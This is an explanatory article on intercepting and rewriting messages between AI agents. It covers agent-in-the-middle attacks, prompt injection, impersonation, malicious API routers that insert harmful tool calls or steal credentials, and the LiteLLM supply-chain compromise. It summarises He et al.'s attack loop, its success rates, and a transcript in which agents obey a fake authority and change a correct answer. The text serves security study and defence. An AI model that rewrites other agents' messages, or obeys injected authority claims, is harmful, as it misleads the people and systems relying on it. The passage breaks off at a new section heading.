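# Interception and rewriting of messages between AI agents

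## What does it mean to rewrite a message between two AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal, such as using software tools or messaging other agents. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and send each other messages, mostly in ordinary text. An attacker who can reach the path between two agents can change a message before it arrives, and it will still appear to come from the original sender. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) named this the agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker changes the messages but not the agents' models, instructions or tools.

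A false message can do more harm when sent to an agent than to a chatbot because the agent acts on it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agentic systems, defines such a system as one that pursues a goal over multiple steps by interpreting instructions, tracking its state, observing its surroundings, choosing an action and using the outcome to choose the next. Where a chatbot may print a wrong answer, an agent given the same false statement may issue a payment, delete a file or pass the statement to another agent that acts on it.

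### Links and communication structures

A link is the one-way path by which one agent's messages reach another. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) represents a multi-agent system as a graph in which agents are points and links are arrows. Two agents that message each other are therefore joined by two links, and an attacker may control one without the other.

The pattern of who may send to whom is the system's communication structure. Its designer usually fixes it in a configuration file before the system runs. Four patterns cover most of what researchers test:

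- Chain: each agent hands its work to the next, like stations on an assembly line.
- Tree: agents at the bottom report to the one above them, which reports upwards in turn.
- Hub: one central agent, often called a supervisor, exchanges messages with all the others, which do not write to each other.
- Mesh: every agent can write to every other agent.

With six agents, a chain has 5 links, a hub has 10 and a full mesh has 30, so the structure also determines how many links an attacker could target. Real systems mix these structures. ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a software company, runs its phases in a chain but lets agents debate within each phase, as He and colleagues describe.

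### How a message reaches a model

When one agent receives a message from another, the software around its language model adds the message to the model's input, along with the agent's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any tool results. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. Developers use role tags to label passages as, for instance, a user's request or a tool's output, but these tags don't necessarily identify which agent wrote each passage.

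Often the only thing that identifies a message's sender is a name written in the text. Microsoft's *Transform Messages for Non-OpenAI Models*, a guide to an older version of the AutoGen framework for building multi-agent systems, explains that models from companies other than OpenAI don't receive the sender's name unless someone writes it into the message body. The guide's example uses two comedian agents, Cathy and Joe, running on a 2024 model. Joe asks for a joke about his name, and Cathy has to ask what his name is. The guide then adds a small function that puts the sender's name in front of every message, and Cathy starts joking about Joe. Near the end of this second run, the model begins one of its own replies with the label that marks Cathy as the speaker, apparently copying the pattern. Anything that can produce text can produce this label, because the label is ordinary text.

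Other frameworks have done much the same. LangChain's *with_agent_name*, a function for the LangGraph framework, writes the agent's name between tags inside the message content. The alternative was a separate name field, which, according to LangChain, only OpenAI's models supported when the company wrote the documentation.

Models do not follow the labels very faithfully, and can go by a text's style instead. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to identify which role a model assigned to each token from the model's internal activity. The training passages were identical except for their role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took text written in the style of a model's own reasoning and tagged it as coming from a user. On average, the classifiers gave it an 85% probability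 of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. The study tested roles such as user and tool rather than the names of fellow agents, so the figures do not directly apply to messages between agents.

An altered message arrives where the genuine one would have, under the right name and in answer to the right question. Even a model that obeyed every label perfectly would still attribute the text to the purported sender, the agent from which the message appears to come. The input differs from an honest one only in the words the attacker changed, and the receiving agent has no copy of the original to compare them with.

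### An invented example: the refund

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents in a hub. A supervisor makes the decisions, a database agent looks up orders, and a payment agent sends the money.

1. A customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones. The supervisor asks the database agent whether the order still qualifies.
2. The database agent finds that the headphones arrived 41 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so it replies that the return window has closed.
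3. On the link from the database agent to the supervisor, the attacker holds this reply, changes it to state that the order is still within the window, adjusts the delivery date to match, and sends it on.
4. The supervisor now has in its input, under the database agent's name, a clear statement that the order qualifies. It approves the refund.
5. The payment agent pays.

The attacker compromised none of the three agents. The database agent found the right record and reported it truthfully, the supervisor applied the shop's rule correctly to the facts it received, and the payment agent followed a valid approval. The attacker controlled only the messages from the database agent to the supervisor, so replacing any of the agents with a fresh copy would not fix the problem. The supervisor's log would show a sensible decision and the database agent's log a correct answer, so an investigator would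 have to compare the two to see the fraud.

He and colleagues define a somewhat stronger attacker than this one, which can read and alter everything sent to one chosen agent, over however many links. But it cannot interfere with the other agents, the traffic between them or any outside database. It knows what task the system is working on, but not the communication structure or which models the agents use. In their 2025 experiments, this attacker still changed what whole systems produced.

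### Compromised agents and planted instructions

Other attacks could have got the same refund approved. Li and colleagues list four ways for hostile content to enter a multi-agent system: through a user's input, through the output of a tool or document search, through a compromised agent, or through tampering with the communication infrastructure. Once inside, the content spreads over the same links however it entered. Its origin may therefore hardly matter to someone measuring the damage, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to prevent the attack, because each route has a different weak point.

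*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) gives a typical definition of an attack through compromised agents, in which the attacker controls some of the agents and makes them output falsehoods to steer the group to a wrong answer chosen in advance, while the other agents stay honest. In the refund case, the database agent itself would write that the window is still open. The message would arrive unaltered and both logs would match, so proof that the database agent sent it and that nobody changed it would not help.

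An attacker can plant instructions in something an agent reads. This is a form of prompt injection, which means putting text into a model's input so that the model treats it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. This can work because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data; they only predict the next token. A dishonest customer of the invented shop might leave such a sentence in an order's delivery notes. The database agent would read it and might then report that the order qualifies. This attacker needs access only to a text field, not to the system's internal traffic.

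The terms used in the literature blur the line between interception and injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) separates injection through user input, injection through tool outputs and "inter-agent injection", which travels in messages between agents and succeeded 31% of the time against a test system of six agents. Inter-agent injection doesn't require interception, though the name suggests it. The attacker in this threat model controls content that at least one agent processes, but not the agents themselves, and the hostile text can travel in a message that nobody has altered on the way. Filters at the system's edge miss both inter-agent injection and interception because they inspect only what comes in from outside, not the messages between agents.

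### Impersonation and the man in the middle

Sending a new message under a false name is the attack most similar to rewriting one, and network security distinguished the two long before language models. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a man-in-the-middle attack as one in which the attacker intercepts data and selectively modifies it in order to pose as one of the parties. In the glossary's example, Alice and Bob try to agree on a secret key without checking who is at the other end. The attacker blocks their direct contact, poses as each to the other and sets up a separate key with each of them. All their messages then pass through the attacker, while Alice and Bob believe they are communicating privately. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) adopts this idea directly and treats tampering with messages between agents as a separate security problem.

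By Shirey's definition, then, interception is a form of impersonation. It differs from other forms in the attacker's position. *A taxonomy of eavesdropping attacks* (Richardson and Hoyland, 2024), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, sorts attackers by position. An attacker on the path, who forwards the traffic, can read, drop or modify every message and add new ones. An attacker who only receives a copy of the traffic may be able to add messages but cannot remove any, so a forged message has to arrive before the genuine one. An attacker off the path cannot see the traffic and can only forge messages.

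An ordinary impersonator is in that last position. To get the refund, this attacker would have to send the supervisor a message in the database agent's name without knowing whether the supervisor had asked anything, which order number it had mentioned or how the database agent usually words its replies. The true answer would still arrive, so the supervisor would hold two messages apparently from the same sender, one saying that the window is open and one saying that it has closed. That contradiction might make even a careless system stop. An interceptor can copy the order number and wording from the real conversation, deliver the altered reply when the supervisor expects one, and hold back the original so that the supervisor never sees the contradiction.

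This makes interception a stronger attack than impersonation, but it is harder to set up because the attacker needs a position between the agents, often a service that relays messages and can read them. Impersonation is easier among agents than it should be. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, observe that agents often recognise each other by conversational context and role descriptions, whereas older distributed systems use cryptographic checks. They see a similar gap for altered messages: agent messages typically carry no cryptographic proof of origin, so a message whose meaning has been changed can pass as a legitimate task.

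There is still little research on these attacks. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and mapped four to the injection of messages between agents and two to agent impersonation. Only four of the 98 sources in Truong-Le and colleagues' review focused mainly on attacks on multi-agent systems. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, nonetheless includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" among its ten main risks for agent systems, separately from poisoned memory and rogue agents.

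### Attack success rate and false positive rate

Studies of these attacks rely on two measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result. What counts as success varies from study to study. He and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system's final output contains a behaviour they chose beforehand or, in attacks meant to shut the system down, if the system refuses the task. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) also uses the share of refusals for the agent-in-the-middle attack, but for several other attacks it uses the error rate, the share of tasks the system gets wrong.

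An error rate overstates the attacker's success, because systems also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. If the shop's agents decide 20 of 100 refund requests wrongly without an attack, and 50 under attack, including the same 20, the error rate under attack is 50%. Li and colleagues count a success only where the untouched system gets the task right and the attacked one gets it wrong, which gives a success rate of 30%. Two papers could therefore report 50% and 30% for the same events.

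A defence's false positive rate is the share of untampered messages or outputs that it wrongly flags or blocks. Even a 2% rate would produce 200 false alarms a day in a system that handles 10,000 untampered messages daily. If an attacker altered ten more messages and the defence caught all of them, only one alarm in 21 would be real. Blocking an untampered message can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

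## Where can an attacker stand between two agents?

The simplest objection to the agent-in-the-middle attack is that an attacker may have nowhere to intercept the messages. Many multi-agent systems run as a single program, which passes messages between agents by copying text within its own memory. Anyone able to change that text there already controls the program and has little need to intercept anything. Agents on separate machines send their messages over a network, but TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, protects them there. An eavesdropper cannot read the messages, and the receiving computer rejects any that were altered on the way.

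*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect messages between agents. It accepts that TLS stops an attacker on the network, but argues that this is not enough when agents communicate through gateways or message brokers run by other companies. These intermediaries decrypt the traffic as a normal part of their work, so they can read and change it.

TLS protects messages only between the two ends of a connection, and an intermediary is one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in an API router, a service that passes requests from an agent's program to the companies that run language models. The program opens an encrypted connection to the router. The router decrypts the request, checks who sent it, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request over a second encrypted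 connection. The response comes back the same way. The router therefore holds the whole exchange as plain text, and the program cannot verify that the response it receives is exactly what the provider sent. Stricter checks of the router's identity would not help, because the router is the service whose address the user entered.

People use routers for ordinary reasons. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists key management, lower costs and the ability to switch to another model when one fails. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Routers also change traffic for legitimate reasons. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a router may convert a request from one provider's format to another's or return a stored answer to a repeated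 question. So an agent's owner can't treat every change to its traffic as an attack.

### One message, hop by hop

Take the invented shop again, and suppose that its agents run on separate servers, exchange messages through a broker and reach their models through a router. The database agent's reply, that the return window has closed, then makes seven stops:

1. The provider's servers, where the database agent's model writes the reply
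2. The router
3. The database agent's program
4. The broker
5. The supervisor's program
6. The router again, which now handles the reply as part of the supervisor's request to its own model
7. The provider's servers again, where the supervisor's model reads the reply

TLS encrypts the six connections between these stops. At each stop the reply is readable, and whoever controls the stop can change it.

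Moving all the shop's agents into one program merges stops 3 to 5 and removes the broker, but the router still handles the reply twice. The single-program objection therefore holds only for systems that connect directly to the provider or run their models on their own machines. A router that serves every agent also has access to more than the one-agent attacker defined by He and colleagues, because each request contains an agent's whole input.

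Where a message is changed also affects what an investigator would find. A change at the broker makes the two agents' logs conflict, as in the original example. If a router rewrites the reply at stop 2, both logs contain the false version, and the database agent appears to have made a mistake. If the reply is changed at stop 6, both logs contain the true version, and the supervisor appears to have ignored it.

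The path may also include more routers than the owner knows of. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example with four hops. A developer buys access from a reseller, the reseller draws on a larger aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company running the model. Each intermediary can read and change everything. The developer chose only the reseller, and an honest router cannot tell whether another has already altered the text.

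### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested whether routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

The study looked mainly at tool calls, the structured instructions a model sends to an agent's program to run a command or use another tool. Crosley describes the procedure from the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each router and used it to run a coding agent on realistic programming tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate AI agent then classified each suspicious case as benign rewriting, potentially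 malicious or confirmed malicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

The researchers also passed credentials through the routers as bait. Some were keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the researchers counted a router as having used a key if activity later appeared on the account. Another was the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency.

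| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took the planted Ethereum | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) inserted malicious code. The rate was 3.6% among paid routers and 2% among free ones, but only one paid router did this, so the figures can't show whether paying makes anyone safer. The researchers lost less than $50 in the Ethereum theft. Fu and colleagues count 18 routers that abused credentials, presumably by adding the 17 and the one, which assumes that no router did both.

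For this sample, 2.1% is a minimum, because the two conditional routers acted maliciously only under particular conditions, and others may do so under conditions that the tests never produced. The figure shouldn't be applied to routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers excluded services for large companies and invitation-only services.

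Some of the access sold in this market is stolen. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations" that resell access to models at a fraction of the retail price, many of them using keys stolen from legitimate customers. In some of the cases Unit 42 handled, thieves ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone noticed.

### Sessions without human approval

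A person who has to approve each command might catch a malicious one. Liu and colleagues came across figures on this while studying how a router that looks harmless can become part of an attack. They set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Other people found these relays and built them into working routes to models. The decoys carried about two billion tokens of traffic, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials.

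In 401 of those 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking anyone. These sessions passed through the decoys, not the 428 tested routers, so the figure describes how some customers of improvised relays work and is not a count of victims. The owners of the sessions had probably never heard of the relays, since they would have chosen only the first router on the path.

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and connected four agent programs to it, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a response was the one the provider had sent. The altered tool calls reached them in a valid format almost every time, but the researchers did not measure how many the agents would have carried out. Fu and colleagues measured this by running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on programming tasks with 400 hand-made malicious changes, from crude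 replacements to versions in which a language model rewrote the surrounding explanation to fit. Without additional safeguards, the agents' defence success rate was 0% for every kind of change.

Filters on the user's side gave only partial protection. In tests by Liu and colleagues on artificial data, a gate that allowed downloads and installations only from approved lists stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. Software that scored tool calls for suspicious features caught 89% of the ordinary attacks, with a false positive rate of 6.7%.

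### A later test found no injected code

In a study published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to programming and installation questions and confirmed no cases of injected code.

This is consistent with the earlier result. If 2.1% of all relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about two times in three. The sample was also not random. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues studied. The requests Wu and colleagues sent were harmless and standalone, with no credentials to steal and no tool calls to execute, so they may not have triggered an attack aimed at working agents. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues warn against pooling the two studies' rates.

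The researchers did find other discrepancies. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls although the request had explicitly disabled them; none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. The relays might have been adding hidden text to the requests or merely inflating the count, and a customer can't tell which. In a multi-agent system, hidden text could change how an agent treats the rest of its input, including messages from other agents.

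### From model traffic to agent messages

The routers in these studies sit between an agent's program and its model, not between two agents. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested whether a router would alter messages from one agent to another.

When agents reach their models through a router, their messages to each other also pass through it as plain text, as at stops 2 and 6 above. A broker between two agents has the same access at stop 4. The measurements also show that some operators who can rewrite traffic do so, which experiments with simulated attackers cannot show. Rewritten messages between agents are as hard for the agent's owner to notice as rewritten model responses, because providers don't sign their responses. Signing is discussed again with other protections for messages.

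An attacker could also be in control of a server that provides an agent's tools. Crosley quotes Liu and colleagues as saying that a server for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, receives requests as plain text and can return forged results. If one agent consults another through an MCP server, the second agent's answer arrives as a tool result, and the server's operator could change it. However, the server has access to much less than a router does, because it receives only the calls made to it and not the agent's whole input.

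The 2.1% rate is not an estimate of how often anyone tampers with messages between agents. A malicious tool call that steals passwords is useful to a thief whatever the agent is working on. To profit from the shop's refund reply, the thief would have to find the right sentence among thousands of messages and know which false statement would release money to the right person. A language model could do that, but it takes more effort for a less certain return. The coding agents' 0% defence rate also does not predict how a supervisor would react to a false report, because a program with automatic approval simply runs a valid tool call, while an agent that reads a false statement may doubt it or check it against something else.

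### The LiteLLM compromises

An honest operator can also lose control of an intermediary. LiteLLM is the most widely used open-source router, and Fu and colleagues count more than 240 million downloads of its packaged server. Companies run it as a gateway on their own servers, and programmers include it in their code.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Their code searched a machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Customers who used the official packaged server were not affected, because it did not install the compromised packages from PyPI.

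FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. A plugin in one of its code editors had automatically installed LiteLLM, which the plugin required. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. The malware stole credentials and also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run software together) and leave a permanent back door on each machine.

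Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public package the name of a private one so that computers install the wrong one. Crosley found the same explanation in the paper by Liu and colleagues. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), instead trace it to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically whenever the company built its software. A compromised copy of the scanner had access to the company's publishing keys, which the attackers used to upload the malicious versions. Dholakia and Jaff's account is the better evidence because they had direct access to the build system, though they called it their present understanding while the investigation continued.

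The malware was well placed to rewrite messages, though neither the maintainers nor FutureSearch report that it did. In both versions, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway's server, through which requests and responses pass. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code also ran every time a Python program started on the machine, whether or not that program used LiteLLM. So even when a system keeps all its agents in one program, an attacker who gets into a package on the machine may be able to reach the messages in memory without any network position. Such an attacker could also do far more harm than altering messages.

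Flaws in genuine versions of LiteLLM can also let attackers into the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had listed one such flaw as actively exploited. It allowed anyone with a login to run commands on the gateway's machine. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* examines whether an attacker could hijack a model's responses directly instead of tricking the model with planted instructions. It reports flaws that allowed a user with few privileges to become an administrator and run code on the gateway.

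The attackers whose aims are known wanted keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* records 2,704 requests, apparently from one automated tool, that tried to make LiteLLM gateways send out the keys to their owners' model accounts. Stolen keys sell readily in the grey market that Unit 42 describes. But an attacker who takes over a gateway to steal its keys can usually also read and change its traffic.

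### Documented cases and laboratory attacks

Outside the laboratory, researchers have found routers rewriting what models send to agents, seen operators use credentials that passed through their services, and recorded attacks on the gateway software. None of these accounts describes an attacker rewriting a message from one agent to another.

The evidence for that attack comes from experiments in which the researchers gave themselves the position between agents. He et al. assumed the attacker already held it. Lun et al. rebuilt the attack from the published description, because no official version was public, and ran it over simulated routes that all led to the same underlying service. They also used a commercial model and an established framework, but described that test as "deployment-oriented", not as evidence from real-world use. They knew of no demonstration of a persistent adversary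 against a multi-agent system.

A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody does this. Liu and colleagues could catch the nine routers because a malicious command opens network connections, changes files or starts processes, which a sandbox can record. A changed delivery date does none of those things, and the refund goes out through the normal payment system.

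## How does the attack work, and how often has it succeeded?

The agent-in-the-middle attack got its name from experiments that He et al. released in February 2025 and published that July in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in Vienna. In these experiments, the attacker controls everything that one chosen agent receives, but nothing else.

The attacker therefore has to work indirectly, by getting the receiving agent to write something that influences the rest of the system. The agent's job limits what the attacker can achieve this way. For instance, an agent that only analyses users' requirements cannot put malicious code into the finished program.

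### The attack loop

The attacker runs a language model of its own and gives it a goal, such as making sure that no question gets an answer. Each time other agents write to the receiving agent, this model does three things:

1. It intercepts the messages.
2. It looks at them alongside the last message it wrote itself, and judges how far the conversation has moved towards the goal.
3. It writes a new message, suited to the receiving agent's role, and delivers it.

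The receiving agent then replies to the other agents under its own name, and the loop repeats at the next exchange. He et al. write the attacker's new message at exchange t as Iₜ = A(Iₜ₋₁, Mₜ, G), where A is the attacker's model, Iₜ₋₁ its previous message, Mₜ the messages it intercepts, and G the goal. The model adjusts each message based on its own reading of the conversation, which takes the place of a reward, and it learns nothing permanently.

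This works best when the attacker can see how the other agents react. In a debate, their replies come back to the receiving agent, so the attacker can read an objection and answer it. In a chain, at least as the researchers describe theirs, the agents pass their analysis only forward, from the first to the second to the third, so the attacker has no reactions to judge. Yet the chain had the highest success rate in 12 of the paper's 16 comparisons between structures. The judging step may therefore matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests, but the researchers did not run the attack without it, so how much it adds is unknown.

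### The systems, tasks and goals

The researchers built their test systems in two frameworks. AutoGen lets developers program conversations between agents fairly freely, while Camel has agents talk in the roles of a user and an assistant. They arranged the agents in four structures:

- Chain: three agents in a row. The attacker intercepts what the second receives.
- Tree: two parents with two children each. The two children of each parent talk to each other and report upwards, and the parents then discuss the answer. The attacker intercepts what one child receives.
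- Mesh: three agents debate in a fixed speaking order. The attacker intercepts what the second speaker receives.
- Random: four agents, with links drawn afresh for each task. The attacker again intercepts what the second agent receives.

In the chain and the tree, the last agent gives the system's answer. In the other two structures, a separate language model reads the whole discussion and produces the answer. Except in tests that compared models, the agents and the attacker all ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

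The tasks were multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU, a test of subject knowledge, and short programming problems from HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974).

The attacker tried to make the system either refuse the task or misbehave in a specified way. On multiple-choice questions, the specified behaviour was to move the letter of its answer four places along the alphabet, so that A became E. On programming problems, it was to add a function that lists the files in users' folders.

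No system is likely to produce a shifted letter or the extra function by accident, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate these success rates.

### Results on AutoGen and Camel

The table gives the success rates for the specified wrong behaviour, in per cent.

| Framework and task | Chain | Tree | Mesh | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| AutoGen, physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
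| AutoGen, HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| AutoGen, MBPP | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Camel, biology | 81.7 | 48.7 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Camel, physics | 77.4 | 52.3 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Camel, HumanEval | 97.6 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 76.5 |
| Camel, MBPP | 98.5 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 73.1 |

On programming problems, the attack succeeded at least 73.1% of the time. He et al. suggest that the other agents have little reason to object to an extra function because it doesn't interfere with the solution, whereas a change to the letter of a correct multiple-choice answer is easier to notice.

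Refusal rates ranged from 63.8% to 99.3% of tasks. On programming problems, the extra function succeeded more often than the refusal in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers conclude that refusal is the easier goal on all tasks, but their figures support this only for the multiple-choice questions.

The refusals are the less worrying result, because an attacker who controls everything an agent receives could often stall the system by delivering nothing. They are more interesting as evidence that one persuaded agent can lead a whole group to give up on a harmless task.

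With AutoGen, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time on biology questions when the agents were in a chain and 43.9% when they were in a mesh. The researchers say the chain is more vulnerable because everything after its second agent depends on what that agent writes, while agents in a mesh can challenge a strange request. This is plausible, but their next experiment complicates it.

### Position, persuasion and choice of model

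When the researchers intercepted messages to the third speaker in the AutoGen mesh instead of the second, the success rate on biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain. So the mesh protected the answer only when the attacker's target spoke in the middle of the debate. Some of the apparent difference between chain and mesh may come from whether the target speaks last. The two structures also reach their answers differently, since the last agent decides in the chain and a separate model decides in the mesh.

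Position also mattered in the tree, where intercepting a parent's messages instead of a child's raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Position made little difference on HumanEval, where nearly every attack with the specified behaviour already worked.

The researchers also wrote three versions of the attacker's standing instructions, from mildly to strongly persuasive. In the weakest, the attacker poses as a security-minded colleague with thin evidence, and in the strongest, it claims to be in charge and calls its demand compulsory. In the AutoGen tree, the attack's success rate on biology questions rose from 19.5% with the weakest version to 27.1% with the middle one and 40.7% with the strongest. In the mesh, it rose from 13.6% to 43.9%. Refusals depended less on persuasion, since even the weakest version produced them on 74.1% of questions in the mesh.

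All the main results come from the strongest version. With the weakest version, the same attacker in the same position succeeded less than half as often in these two AutoGen systems.

The researchers tried three versions of OpenAI's GPT models both for the attacker and for the agents under attack. Stronger models made the attacker more effective and the agents more resistant. These results don't show which side would gain if both improved together.

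### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that write software, trying to add the extra function. MetaGPT imitates a software company in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer pass work along a chain. Intercepting the messages sent to any one of these four agents succeeded on 75.7% to 100% of tasks. The researchers attributed this to the chain and to the lack of any step to monitor or correct messages. They left out the agent that tests the code because it cannot change the code.

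The lowest success rates against MetaGPT, 75.7% on HumanEval and 80.4% on MBPP, came from intercepting messages to the engineer, the agent that writes the program. Attacks earlier in the process succeeded at least 90% of the time. This may be because a demand inserted early reaches the engineer as part of another agent's finished design, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

ChatDev gave very different results depending on the role:

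| Agent whose incoming messages the attacker controlled | SoftwareDev | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chief executive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chief technology officer | 45.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Programmer | 63.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% |

The researchers attribute the attack's complete failure on two of the roles to ChatDev's design, which fixes the goal and the form of the output for each phase of a project. In the opening phase, for example, the agents may discuss only what kind of product to make, so a demand for extra code doesn't fit the output and never reaches the agents who write the program. The technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, where the same demand fits.

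The zero success rates are good evidence that a narrow, fixed output can stop an instruction from being passed on, but they don't show that messages to ChatDev's chief executive are safe to leave unprotected. The tests on these systems tried only one goal, which was about code. An attempt to make ChatDev build the wrong kind of product would have fit the rules of the opening phase.

The figures for SoftwareDev, a set of larger projects published with MetaGPT, call for caution because the sample was probably very small. The researchers used only the published tasks because the full set was not public, and the two non-zero ChatDev results match 5 and 7 successes out of 11. The 100% result for MetaGPT in all four roles may therefore rest on about a dozen projects, whereas HumanEval and MBPP contain hundreds of problems.

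### Instructions instead of altered facts

The paper includes a transcript of a successful attack, in which agents are asked what kind of selection occurs when a change in the environment favours the tallest giraffes. One agent correctly answers directional selection, option A. The intercepted agent then announces, as though it managed the testing platform, that agents must now encode their answers before submitting them. Its colleague thanks it for the update and changes A to E. The closing summary explains the biology correctly but gives E as the final answer.

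This counts as a success by the researchers' definition. The agents obeyed a strange new rule because it came from a colleague who claimed authority, but none of them came to believe anything false about giraffes.

The refund fraud uses a false statement about a delivery, which the supervisor has no reason to doubt, and gives no instructions. The attack by He and colleagues is closer to prompt injection over an internal link. Their success rates measure how often GPT-4o agents followed a suspicious instruction, not how often an agent would believe an altered fact. The rate for altered facts could be higher, because a plausible fact raises fewer questions than a strange instruction. It could also be lower in a system where several agents hold the same information and can correct each other.

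*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* makes the related criticism that the attack needs a handwritten template for every type of task and uses persuasion so obvious that a filter could catch it. That paper presents a competing attack, so its criticism may be biased, but the giraffe transcript supports it.

In the transcript, the intercepted agent also repeats the false announcement in its own name. The other agents then receive genuine messages from an agent that the attacker has persuaded. The attacker tampers only once, with a message on its way to the intercepted agent, and everything after that looks like an attack through a compromised agent. A check for altered messages would have to catch that first one, because the later messages arrive as they were sent.

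### One agent's messages can mean several links

To control everything one agent receives, an attacker may need to control one link or several. The second agent in the chain receives messages over one link, as does a child in the tree, which receives them only from its sibling. In the mesh of three, each agent receives messages from the other two, so the attacker must control two of the six links. A parent in the tree receives messages over three links, two from children and one from the other parent.

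The rise from 40.7% to 67.4% in the AutoGen tree could therefore be due to the parent's greater influence on the answer, the attacker's control over more of what the parent reads, or both. The results also don't show what an attacker with a single link could do in a mesh, where the receiving agent would still get honest messages from another agent. Li and colleagues tampered with one link at a time and found average success rates of about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh on customer service tasks.

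### Inconsistent figures

Some of the numbers in the 2025 paper contradict each other. For Camel on biology questions, the main table gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the mesh. The later tables on position and persuasion reverse the two figures for what should be the same tests. Someone evidently swapped them, but it isn't clear where. Camel's most resistant structure on these questions was the tree if the main table is right, or the mesh if the later tables are.

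The comparison of models has a similar problem. In the main table, 43.9% is the result for biology questions in an AutoGen mesh with GPT-4o on both sides. In the discussion of models, 43.9% is the result for a weaker attacker running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the GPT-4o result is 57.9%. Several HumanEval figures also differ by a few percentage points between tables, and one of them, for refusals in the Camel mesh, differs by 13 points.

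The main finding holds because the rates are high on either reading. But this ambiguity makes small differences between structures hard to trust, particularly since the tables give a single figure for each configuration and don't show how much it would vary between runs.

### Later tests of the same attack

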